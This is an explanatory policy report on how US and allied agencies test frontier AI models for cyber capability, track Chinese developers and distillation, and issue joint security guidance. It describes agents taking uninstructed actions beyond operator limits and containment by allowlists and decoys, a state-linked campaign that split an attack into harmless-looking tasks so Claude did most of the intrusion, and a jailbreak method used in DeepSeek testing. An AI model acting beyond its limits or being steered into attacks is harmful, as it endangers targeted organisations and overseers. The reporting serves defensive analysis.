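| Choosing the "trusted partners" who get the model early | Developer and government together | Yes |

Under the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model "to other trusted partners", such as the companies that received Mythos Preview to repair their own software. News reports often described the 30 days as a period before public release, but the public might get the model weeks or months after the partners do, or never. Thirty days is the maximum, so a developer could offer a week. The order does not specify what should happen when a company skips the partner stage and releases a model to everyone at once.

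Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, pointed out that a developer can refuse to hand over a model but cannot refuse the designation. He is right about the text, but the NSA has less practical power before a release than after it. Without access to an unreleased model, the agency can hardly score it unless it relies on the company's own results or on intelligence. Once the model is on sale, the NSA can test it like any other customer, and the company may not learn the result, because the agencies share assessments with developers only "as appropriate".

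The label carries no penalty. The order rules out any mandatory licence or approval before release, and it does not make anything else conditional on early access. The label may even appeal to a company, because Trump told CISA to help federal agencies, local authorities and operators of services such as rural hospitals obtain covered models for their own defence. The order also created a clearinghouse for the software flaws that such models find.

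### What the government has disclosed since June

On 3 August a White House official said the voluntary AI safety tests were ready. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported that the official did not immediately explain which measurements the government would use or how it would report results. The announcement came days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The White House invited Anthropic, and reportedly OpenAI and Google, to a meeting about the tests the next day.

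Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that those three companies had already reviewed a draft of the framework. The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House also did not publish the framework that sets out how companies take part, although it is unclassified. In the same month, it told major developers that the programme would exclude open-weight models, whose internal settings anyone can download and change.

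That exclusion matters because early access would be more useful for open-weight models than for ones a company can still modify or withdraw. The NSA can download an open-weight model on the day of its release and test it as thoroughly as it likes, but so can attackers, and the developer cannot take the model back. However, many open-weight models come from developers abroad, who would have little reason to show them to the NSA first.

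Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, gave the clearest public account of the agency's aims at a conference in Maryland on 27 August. "We want access to all the models," he said, adding that the leading developers were having many conversations on the subject. He did not name the companies or say whether any had supplied an unreleased model. Defense One noted that his remarks did not establish that the early-access programme was fully operating.

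In *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, Hale (2026) reported on 3 September that federal agencies faced a lawsuit and criticism for revealing so little about how they test frontier models. The critics included Protect Democracy, a campaign group.

The agencies have been more open about how companies should run their own tests. On 16 October CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for containing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) during training and evaluation. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* shows that by then CAISI and the NSA's AI security centre had both replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their names.

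The document covers what the agencies call an "SI control incident", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's limits. The agencies advise companies to restrict an agent's network connections to an approved list and to plant decoys that reveal when it has gone somewhere it should not. They also want companies to stop unsafe runs and to report incidents and near misses to CAISI and the NSA. These reports could give both bodies evidence about loss of control that the cyber benchmark was not designed to collect, but reporting is voluntary, so companies may leave out the most embarrassing cases.

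### What the NSA does with the models, and the reported cost

The NSA's testing of models overlaps with its use of them. According to Defense One, the New York Times reported in August, citing current and former officials, that the agency was experimentally using versions of Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and to see how well the model could identify weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. If the officials are right, the NSA has an interest in acquiring models that are dangerously good at hacking, while also deciding which models meet that description.

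A national security directive from June similarly told defence and intelligence agencies to form "deep, proactive partnerships" with the industry and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. It also encouraged them to buy from several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

An intelligence agency that rents its best tools can lose them through a decision made in another department, as the NSA's experience with Anthropic shows. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to relax restrictions on some military uses of its models. Anthropic sued, and a judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The NSA obtained exceptions and kept working with the company, but parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5, a later version, during a separate dispute over export controls.

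Running the models inside the government is expensive. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026) reported in May, citing current and former officials, that the White House had approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy advanced chips for the intelligence agencies. The Next Web described the same sum as emergency funding for data centres that would run AI on top-secret networks, and reported that a shortage of chips had kept the agencies from fully installing or testing the latest tools.

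Both accounts are press reports about a secret request, and no published budget confirms the amount. Congress controls federal spending, so White House approval does not guarantee the money. Most of the equipment would presumably serve analysts and operators, so even an accurate figure would not show what the testing programme costs. The reported shortage matters more for testing, because even if a company offers its model, the NSA cannot start a classified test on its own network until it has the machines to run it.

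### Britain's AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and relies on voluntary agreements with developers. Microsoft signed one at about the same time as it signed its agreement with CAISI.

In 2023 the government appointed GCHQ's director, Anne Keast-Butler, to the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute. The institute, GCHQ and the NCSC are also partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024. These connections give the testers access to expertise on real attackers and give GCHQ a way to get the test results. The public record does not show which unpublished results GCHQ receives.

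Unlike the NSA, the institute publishes some of its work. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 stated that models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from roughly one time in ten in early 2024. Its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview gives more detail about method.

The institute used two kinds of test. In the simpler kind, known as capture the flag, the model has to find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

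The harder test, which the institute calls "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and failure at one step can block all later steps. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of its ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

The institute published the number of attempts, so readers can calculate how uncertain the result is. Three successes in ten attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate between about 7 and 65 per cent. The test therefore shows that the model can take over such a network, but it gives only a rough estimate of how often it would succeed.

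The institute also noted that the simulated network had no defenders and few of the security tools a real company would use, and that the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. It concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had a way in, but that the test could not show whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

The institute can publish an evaluation of this kind without publishing the answers. Readers learn what the task was, how often the model succeeded, how its predecessor did and why the result might mislead. A weakness of the British approach is that it depends on foreign companies and, through them, on the American government. In June 2026 the institute lost access to Anthropic's newest models when the American government restricted their use by foreigners, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost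 All' US Classified Systems in Hours*.

### Senator Warner's claim about classified systems

Mark Warner, the Democratic vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, spoke publicly about a secret test of Mythos at a Senate Banking Committee hearing on 11 June 2026. He said that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems", and did so "not in weeks but in hours". He attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command.

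Warner is better placed than most politicians to know, and he named his source. But the public has only his summary of what Rudd told him. The NSA and Anthropic both declined to comment when the Associated Press asked them about it later that month.

An unnamed American official partly confirmed this on 23 June, telling the Associated Press that Anthropic and the intelligence agencies had run tests together through Project Glasswing, the company's programme for sharing Mythos with defenders. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) quotes the official as saying that the model identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time.

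In both versions, a test took place, the systems were sensitive and the model worked fast, but the versions differ on what it achieved. Breaking into a system requires more than finding a vulnerability, because the attacker must also exploit it and get past any other defences. The British simulation shows how much harder this can be, since even Mythos Preview usually failed somewhere along the 32 steps.

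The meaning of "almost all" is equally uncertain. Warner spoke of "our classified systems", which suggests every secret network the government has. IBTimes UK paraphrased him as meaning nearly every system the testers had tried the model on, which might be a handful. Agencies generally keep classified networks apart from the public internet, so the testers presumably made the task easier by placing the model inside or giving it a connection that a foreign attacker would first have to obtain. If they also gave it the software's source code, the task was easier still.

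More than 100 cyber security experts and executives wrote to the administration in June, asking it to lift the restrictions on Anthropic's models. They called the Mythos models "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and many said they regularly used other models for the same work. They did not address Warner's account of the test. If they are right, other models might have found many of the same flaws, and the result is as much evidence about the state of the classified systems as about Anthropic's model.

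The unnamed official's narrower version is more believable. It fits the known difference between finding flaws and using them, and it is consistent with the later New York Times report that the NSA was trying Mythos against the defences of military networks. Even the narrower version is worrying, because a skilled adversary might also find a flaw that a model can find in hours. Warner's stronger version could also be true. The NSA could settle much of the question without naming any systems by stating how many it tested, what access the model had at the start and how many the model entered.

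### The argument over a secret benchmark

Koopman's broader complaint was that the NSA decides using a benchmark "you can't see or contest". The law firm Ropes & Gray said that developers may not know in advance whether a model will cross the threshold, and that the criteria never go through the public consultation usual for federal standards. It also said that a voluntary programme can become an expectation, so that a company that stays out looks careless, and that foreign developers might hesitate to submit a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

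Secrecy also makes it harder to detect unfair treatment. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, was worried that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could open the way to "weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is an obvious example of such a conflict. A benchmark could be misused in the same way, and a company that suspected bias would have no published standard to check its score against. There is no evidence so far that the NSA has misused the benchmark.

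Honest mistakes are probably the more common danger. A test may contain a broken task or reward a lucky guess. It may also miss a skill because the testers gave the model too little time or the wrong tools. Rival companies and academics have good reason to look for such errors in a public benchmark, but the NSA depends on its own staff and the few outsiders it clears to find them in a classified one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues for verifiable evidence in place of "institutional faith".

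The case for secrecy is still serious, although the White House has not set it out in the order. Secret tasks stay out of models' training data. A developer who knew the exact threshold could tune a model to score just below it. A realistic test of advanced hacking may also include flaws that nobody has fixed yet, or methods that the NSA itself uses, and publishing the test would reveal them to the attackers the order is meant to stop.

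These reasons apply fully to the tasks and their solutions, and less strongly to the exact threshold. They are much weaker for the programme's rules, which the White House has not published even though they are not classified. They do not explain why the government could not disclose how many models it has tested or designated, or whether a company can ask for a second test. The British evaluation of Mythos Preview shows that a testing body can report a test's design, results and limitations while keeping the test material private.

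The NSA could address a developer's objection without full publication. It could show the results to company employees with security clearances, which the order already permits, and let independent experts with clearances check the test for errors. Neither step would help the public judge whether the threshold is sensible. Outsiders would need comparable results from a civilian tester to judge that, but CAISI has reportedly been told to stop publishing its reports.

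## How agencies track foreign AI developers and the copying of American models

American agencies can ask an American company for early access to its model, but a Chinese developer has little reason to agree. So the agencies have to judge a foreign developer's progress from what it buys and builds, whom it hires, what it releases and who uses its models. Outsiders can learn much of this without secret sources.

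| What to watch | What is public | What usually takes secret or private information |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Company accounts, trade data | Smuggled chips, and who rents capacity abroad |
| Data centres | Satellite images, planning and power records | What the machines inside are working on |
| Staff | Authors of papers, job advertisements | Who has moved to secret or military projects |
| Models | Downloadable weights, technical papers, test scores | Unreleased models and failed training runs |
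| Use by the state | Procurement notices, military journals | How well the systems work in operations |

Chips are the earliest warning sign, because a developer needs thousands of them before it can train a leading model. A Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, cited by the online law and security journal Just Security, put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74 per cent and China's at 14 per cent. But a count of chips inside China misses those that Chinese companies rent elsewhere. In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that data centres across Asia had long rented capacity to Chinese customers. The developer Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, had reportedly delayed its releases after Washington tightened the rules on such rentals.

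Models are the best public evidence of what a foreign developer can do. Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which foreign agencies can test freely, but these developers are less open about what happens before release. *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, an analysis by Colville, a specialist at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, found that many Chinese labs withhold details of their internal safety tests. Z.AI also removed a public list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found, and now says it will publish future findings through state databases.

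Evidence of state use is patchier. CNAS (2026), an American defence think tank, reports that a Chinese military unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system powered by DeepSeek's models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) devoted an annex of a joint report in November to Zhipu and the Chinese military's Cyberspace Force, and put other material in a classified annex. The committee also found that American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of this use is hard to track. A business that downloads a model can run it on its own machines without telling anyone.

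Analysts can also misread the evidence. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American accounts of China's AI strength mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities, and single examples for general patterns. A large new data centre may be half empty, and a military journal may describe a system that nobody has built.

### The advisory of 8 September 2026

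On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies made the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026).

A developer writes a large set of questions and tasks, sends them to a stronger model and stores the answers. It then trains its own model to produce similar answers, which gives that model some of the stronger one's abilities. The method works especially well if the answers include the chain of thought, the intermediate steps a model writes out before reaching a conclusion. The developer does all this without breaking into a computer or obtaining the stronger model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how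 the model behaves.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* explains that American companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions for customers. The three agencies accept that distillation is legitimate, but they object to Chinese companies using it on American models through disguised accounts and in violation of the providers' terms of use.

According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens (words or parts of words) through millions of requests since at least late 2024. They took these from versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. To get around geographical restrictions, the companies allegedly used "transfer stations", grey-market intermediaries that pass on requests and hide their origin. They also shared premium subscriptions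 among teams of developers. When a provider blocked one route, the companies' systems switched to another.

MiniMax allegedly used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to develop its own software, and instructed it to respond as a MiniMax product. Moonshot allegedly took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. Anthropic introduced Fable 5 in June 2026 and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot could probably have used the data only in the last stages of training.

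The agencies wrote that the Chinese government was "likely" aware of the campaigns. Intelligence analysts use "likely" to mean a probability of 55 to 80 per cent, but an advisory for companies may use the word in its everyday sense. Saying that the government knew about the campaigns is also a much weaker charge than saying it directed them. CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes a practice that Beijing tacitly encourages but does not direct.

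The agencies asked AI companies to look for suspicious use, weaken the answers they give suspected copiers, and share information with one another. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists signs such as accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that quickly reach their limit. A provider can then show less of the model's reasoning, vary the style of its answers, or move the customer to a weaker model without notice. Sharing information matters because a company that spreads its requests over several providers may not look unusual to any of them.

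These measures could also hurt innocent customers. A legitimate business that has automated its work may use a model around the clock too. If a provider wrongly suspects the business, it gets worse answers and has no way of knowing that it should complain.

### Where the evidence came from

The only source the agencies cite in their passages on DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun is DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model, which they use only for the cost of training. Readers can therefore only infer how much of the other evidence came from AI companies.

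It was probably a large part, because only the provider of a model, and any intermediary, can normally see which accounts sent which requests. American companies had also been making the same accusation for some time. Fortune (2025) reported in January 2025 that David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, had said there was "substantial evidence" against DeepSeek. He attributed the evidence to OpenAI and gave no details. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through thousands of fraudulent accounts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026).

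The White House followed in April, when its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent a memo on "industrial-scale" campaigns. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had already made such claims. Two days after the September advisory, Anthropic published another report. According to WDEZ, it accused seven China-based labs, including Xiaomi, which is not among the six companies the agencies named.

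The agencies also describe how the Chinese companies checked whether an American provider had tampered with its answers, and they state which Chinese model particular data went into. These details would be hard to find in a provider's records, though a provider could guess at them from the timing and content of requests. Reliable information would more likely come from inside the Chinese companies, through an informant, intercepted communications or leaked files. The NSA may have such sources, but the agencies may also have repeated a provider's guess.

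Some details in the agencies' lists are odd. They list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Two of these came out after that period: OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September. DeepSeek had released R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but they did not say so. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away under a licence that lets anyone build on the model. These oddities suggest that nobody checked the lists closely, but they do not refute the main charge.

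The agencies did not give enough support for their claim that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. A few billion distilled tokens would be a tiny fraction of the 14.8 trillion tokens of text on which DeepSeek reported training V3. But developers use distilled data mainly in the later stages of training, when a small amount of good material can change how a model reasons. A commentator at Interconnect, a technology newsletter, argues that some Chinese labs have come to rely on distillation but others do not need it. He thinks losing it would hurt independent labs more than large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi, which have valuable data of their own.

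The agencies also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it left out the cost of the distilled data. Their criticism had some merit, but DeepSeek had already warned in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete with the companies they accuse and would gain from government action against those companies. Their evidence may still be accurate, and they know their own customers better than any agency does. But an agency that receives only records a company has selected cannot easily tell what the company left out. The agency could ask for the raw records, or compare records from several providers to see whether the same networks of accounts appear.

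People outside government have weaker tools. The University of Virginia's *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* suggests looking for the stronger model's distinctive language in the weaker one. This can mislead, because a developer that trains on ordinary web pages will pick up some of the AI-written text that now fills the internet. Chinese publications offer more independent support. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found research that openly discusses imitating the reasoning of Western models. These papers show that Chinese researchers want to use the method, but they do not prove what the six companies did.

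### Beijing's reply

China's Ministry of Commerce answered the next day. Its spokesperson called the accusation baseless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique, according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). But the ministry did not specifically deny that Chinese companies had distilled American models. It accused the United States of using its security agencies to protect private business interests, and called the geographical restrictions in American user agreements unfair. It also threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

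DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The state-run Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had provided no evidence. The agencies had given plenty of detail, though readers could check little of it.

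The ministry's charge of double standards has some basis. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post report that the American company Thinking Machines used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data. Moonshot publishes that model's weights for others to use, so this differs from buying access through disguised accounts. The case of xAI is more awkward because the agencies list its Grok among the models that Chinese companies copied, while Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* notes that Elon Musk admitted in court to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models.

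### Testing the Chinese models

Testing a finished model avoids much of this argument, because a tester can measure what the model does without knowing how its developer trained it. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directs CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results.

CAISI's first major evaluation, released that September, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and others built by CAISI with universities and federal agencies. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the best American model solved over 20 per cent more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model. When testers used a common method of getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per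 cent for the American models.

CAISI's measurements are more careful, and so more reliable, than the official statements about them. The announcement stated that DeepSeek's models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models", but the supporting figure is for only one American model, which cost 35 per cent less on average. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report made clear that "American AI dominates".

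CAISI's later report on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking also needs careful reading. CAISI called the model only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber tasks and mathematics. Both models scored 40 per cent on one cyber benchmark, but on the other Kimi scored 50.5 per cent and DeepSeek 36.7, which is more than a modest difference. Kimi agreed with about 26 per cent of Chinese Communist Party talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English, so a test in English alone would have missed most of the censorship.

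Officials often express the gap between countries in months. CAISI (2026) estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek itself estimated three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. The estimates may differ because the testers chose different tasks or compared DeepSeek's model with different American models. Such estimates also cover only published models, and neither country publishes all of its models.

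*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026), a joint British and American evaluation, is the most useful public test for cyber threats. It measured how far Kimi K3 could get in exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any program on the target. The best American models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

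The testers also used "The Last Ones", the simulated company network on which the British institute had tested Claude Mythos Preview in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 took over the whole network in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent.

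The British institute's figures suggest that Kimi K3, an open-weight model, was roughly five months behind a leading American model on a test using one simulated network without defenders. Its average was close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February 2026. The lag would be longer on the browser test, where Kimi K3 failed completely at the final stage.

The comparison also understates the practical danger because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A criminal may therefore get more help from the weaker Chinese model than from a stronger American one that refuses.

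More recent evidence suggests a wider gap. Tom's Hardware reported in late November that Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind because of tighter chip controls and better defences against distillation. The best Chinese model scored 47 on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best American model scored 65. But the company had recently changed its method, which slightly lowered the relative position of Chinese models. If CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, private indexes like this one will become more important to the public.

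### A hacking campaign that a company discovered

Agencies also depend on companies to learn how foreign governments use American models. In September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code and investigated for about ten days. It published its findings in November, stating with high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it called GTG-1002.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Its operators posed as employees of a legitimate security firm testing defences. They split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude made mistakes, such as reporting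 passwords that did not work.

Anthropic informed the authorities and the victims it had identified. An intelligence agency may already have known about the group, but the public first learned of the campaign from Anthropic. The company was well placed to discover it because the provider of an AI model can see the instructions an intruder gives the model, whereas a victim can see the intruder on its network but not those instructions.

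The public could check little of Anthropic's account. The company did not publish its evidence for blaming the Chinese state, and security researchers complained that it had not published the technical traces, such as network addresses, that defenders use to search for the same attacker.

An Anthropic report had also made public the data-extortion operation that Gabbard described to senators in March 2026. The company's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further operations that it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and says that Anthropic shared intelligence with the authorities "where appropriate". According to WDEZ, AI carried out or coordinated the work in most of these operations. Anthropic chose which cases to describe, so this does not mean that AI now runs most cyber attacks.

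### The NSA's centre and the duties in law

In September 2023, the NSA announced its AI Security Center, which is meant to help protect AI systems that matter to national security from theft and tampering. It is part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private companies. It gives AI companies an established place to send reports, although the public record does not show how many the NSA receives.

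Congress gave the centre a more specific task in the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which became law in December 2025 as part of the annual defence act. The NSA's director, acting through the centre, must write an "AI Security Playbook" on how to defend the most advanced AI technology from theft. This includes identifying weak points in data centres and at AI developers, and the components or information that would help a thief most. Model weights are an obvious example, since someone who steals them has the whole model rather than an imitation. The playbook is guidance that companies are not required to follow.

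The president's AI Action Plan contains the broadest instruction to track foreign developers. It tells the intelligence community to prioritise, collect and distribute intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects with national security implications, working with CAISI, the Energy Department and the White House. It also tells the Defense Department and ODNI to keep comparing how far American and foreign security agencies have adopted AI. Because both instructions come from the president rather than Congress, a later president could drop them without a vote in Congress.

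Legal reporting duties are narrower. For example, the law does not require the Annual Threat Assessment to include a section on AI. An intelligence act passed in December 2019 required the Director of National Intelligence to report on foreign governments' use of deepfakes, including the technical abilities of China and Russia. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee called for more, with groups of recommendations headed "Know What Is Running" and "Impose Costs on Illicit Extraction".

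## How the Five Eyes cyber agencies produce joint guidance and warnings

The NSA, the FBI and CISA signed the September advisory on distillation without any foreign partner, but since 2023 they have worked with allied agencies on a series of public documents about AI. Most are technical guides for people who build, buy or run AI systems, but the statement of 22 June 2026 was a warning to company boards.

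### How a joint document comes about

Outsiders can learn part of the process from the finished documents and the accompanying announcements, which give the fullest account for the *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* of November 2023. The British NCSC said in *UK and US develop new global guidelines for AI security* that it had led the work and developed the text with CISA, in cooperation with industry experts and 21 other agencies and ministries. The contributors included Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir, according to ASIS International's *U.S., UK Release Guidelines to Ensure Security Is Baked into Artificial Intelligence*.

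The NCSC also announced that agencies from 17 other countries had confirmed they would "endorse and co-seal" the guidelines. An agency co-seals a document by adding its emblem beside the others to show that it supports the content.

| Step | What the record shows | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One agency leads | Announcements often identify a lead, such as Britain's NCSC in 2023 | Documented |
| The lead agency writes the first draft | Announcements do not describe the drafting | Inferred |
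| Companies and other experts contribute | The NCSC acknowledged industry's help in 2023 | Documented for 2023 |
| Partners comment on the draft | Partners appear as "co-authors" | Inferred |
| Each agency decides whether to sign | The NCSC reported confirmations, and the signatories vary between documents | Documented, but not the reasons |
| The agencies publish together | Their releases carry the same date or neighbouring dates | Documented |

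The inference about comments is fairly safe, since an agency is unlikely to put its emblem on a text it has not read. How much each partner changes is unknown. A small agency may rewrite a chapter or contribute only its name.

The lists of signatories are better evidence that each agency decides for itself whether to sign. The FBI signed the 2023 and 2024 guidance but not the May 2026 guidance on AI agents. The NSA signed the guidance on agents but not a guide that the other agencies published that October. Neither agency explained why. Each may have disagreed with something in the document, thought the subject was outside its job, or run out of time.

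Even the agencies' own lists can differ. The NCSC's press release of 27 November 2023 lists 22 organisations. *Introducing the guidelines for secure AI*, a blog post published the same day by an NCSC policy official identified only as Claire W, lists 23. The extra one is Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. It may have joined at the last moment, or somebody may have copied an old list.

Publication is the easiest step to follow. CISA (2023) dated its announcement of the guidelines 26 November, a day before the NCSC and the NSA (2023) dated theirs. The Australian and American agencies dated the joint statement 22 June 2026, and New Zealand's NCSC announced it on 23 June. Time zones probably explain both gaps.

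The Australian copy of the June statement and the one in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) share a typing error, a small L instead of a capital I in the same two mentions of "AI". The NSA changed "defence" to the American "defense" but kept the error, so both agencies evidently worked from the same final text. The agencies did not identify a lead for this statement. The Australian copy uses both "defence" and "organization", as is normal in Canada, but it also contains one "Prioritise", so the spelling is weak evidence about who wrote it.

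Each agency can add its own message around the shared text. In its *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, Australia's ASD warned of regulatory penalties and exposure of sensitive data, which the joint text does not mention. In NCSC-NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026), Catriona Robinson told New Zealand organisations to prepare for a significant increase in vulnerabilities and incidents. She said her agency was working with vendors that had tested frontier models, and with the departments carrying out the government's digital plans.

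The agencies sometimes publish advice separately. In November 2026 several of them did so on agentic offensive frameworks, programs that use AI agents to automate stages of a cyber attack. The FBI issued a warning on 13 November, followed by Britain's NCSC on 24 November and CISA on 30 November. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) noted that the advice overlapped heavily. Publishing separately is presumably faster, because an agency does not have to agree on wording with five or six partners. The need for agreement may also help explain why the joint documents tend to be general.

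### The guidance from 2023 to 2026

| Date | Document | Lead | Other signatories | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development* | Britain's NCSC, with CISA | 21 agencies and ministries, making 18 countries in all | Building AI systems |
| April 2024 | *Deploying AI Systems Securely* | NSA | CISA, FBI, and the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British cyber security agencies | Running systems that somebody else built |
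| May 2025 | *AI Data Security* | NSA | CISA, FBI, and the Australian, New Zealand and British agencies | Protecting the data AI systems use |
| May 2026 | *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* | Apparently Australia's agency | CISA, NSA, and the Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies | Limiting what AI agents can do |
| October 2026 | *Managing AI Token Consumption for Operational Resilience* | Canada's agency | CISA, and the Australian, New Zealand and British agencies | Keeping AI services available and affordable |

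The agencies wrote the 2023 guidelines mainly for companies that provide AI systems, including those that build on another company's model. The guidelines cover the design, development, deployment and operation of all types of AI, not only frontier models. Their central principle is "secure by design", which means developers treat security as a requirement from the start rather than fixing the product after customers have bought it. CISA added that companies should take responsibility for their customers' security outcomes.

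The signatories went well beyond the Five Eyes and included every G7 country, as well as Chile, Nigeria and Singapore. South Korea's signatory was its National Intelligence Service, so the list included more than cyber security agencies.

The guidance of 15 April 2024 was for users of AI, whereas the guidance issued five months earlier was for its makers. It was the first publication of the NSA's AI Security Center, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NSA Launches Guidance for Secure AI Deployment*. The NSA (2024) wrote it for the owners of national security systems and for defence companies that use AI from an outside supplier. In *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), the civilian agency CISA recommended it to any organisation that uses externally supplied AI. The guidance covers preparing the network, continuously protecting the AI system, and operating and maintaining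 it. All seven signatories came from the Five Eyes countries, while the earlier guidance had signatories from 18 countries.

In May 2025 the NSA's centre led work on guidance about a narrower problem, securing the data that AI systems learn from and use. An attacker who can insert false examples into training data may change how a model behaves without breaking into the company that runs it. The guidance also covers corrupted data from suppliers and data that gradually stops matching the conditions in which the system operates. Canada's agency did not co-author it.

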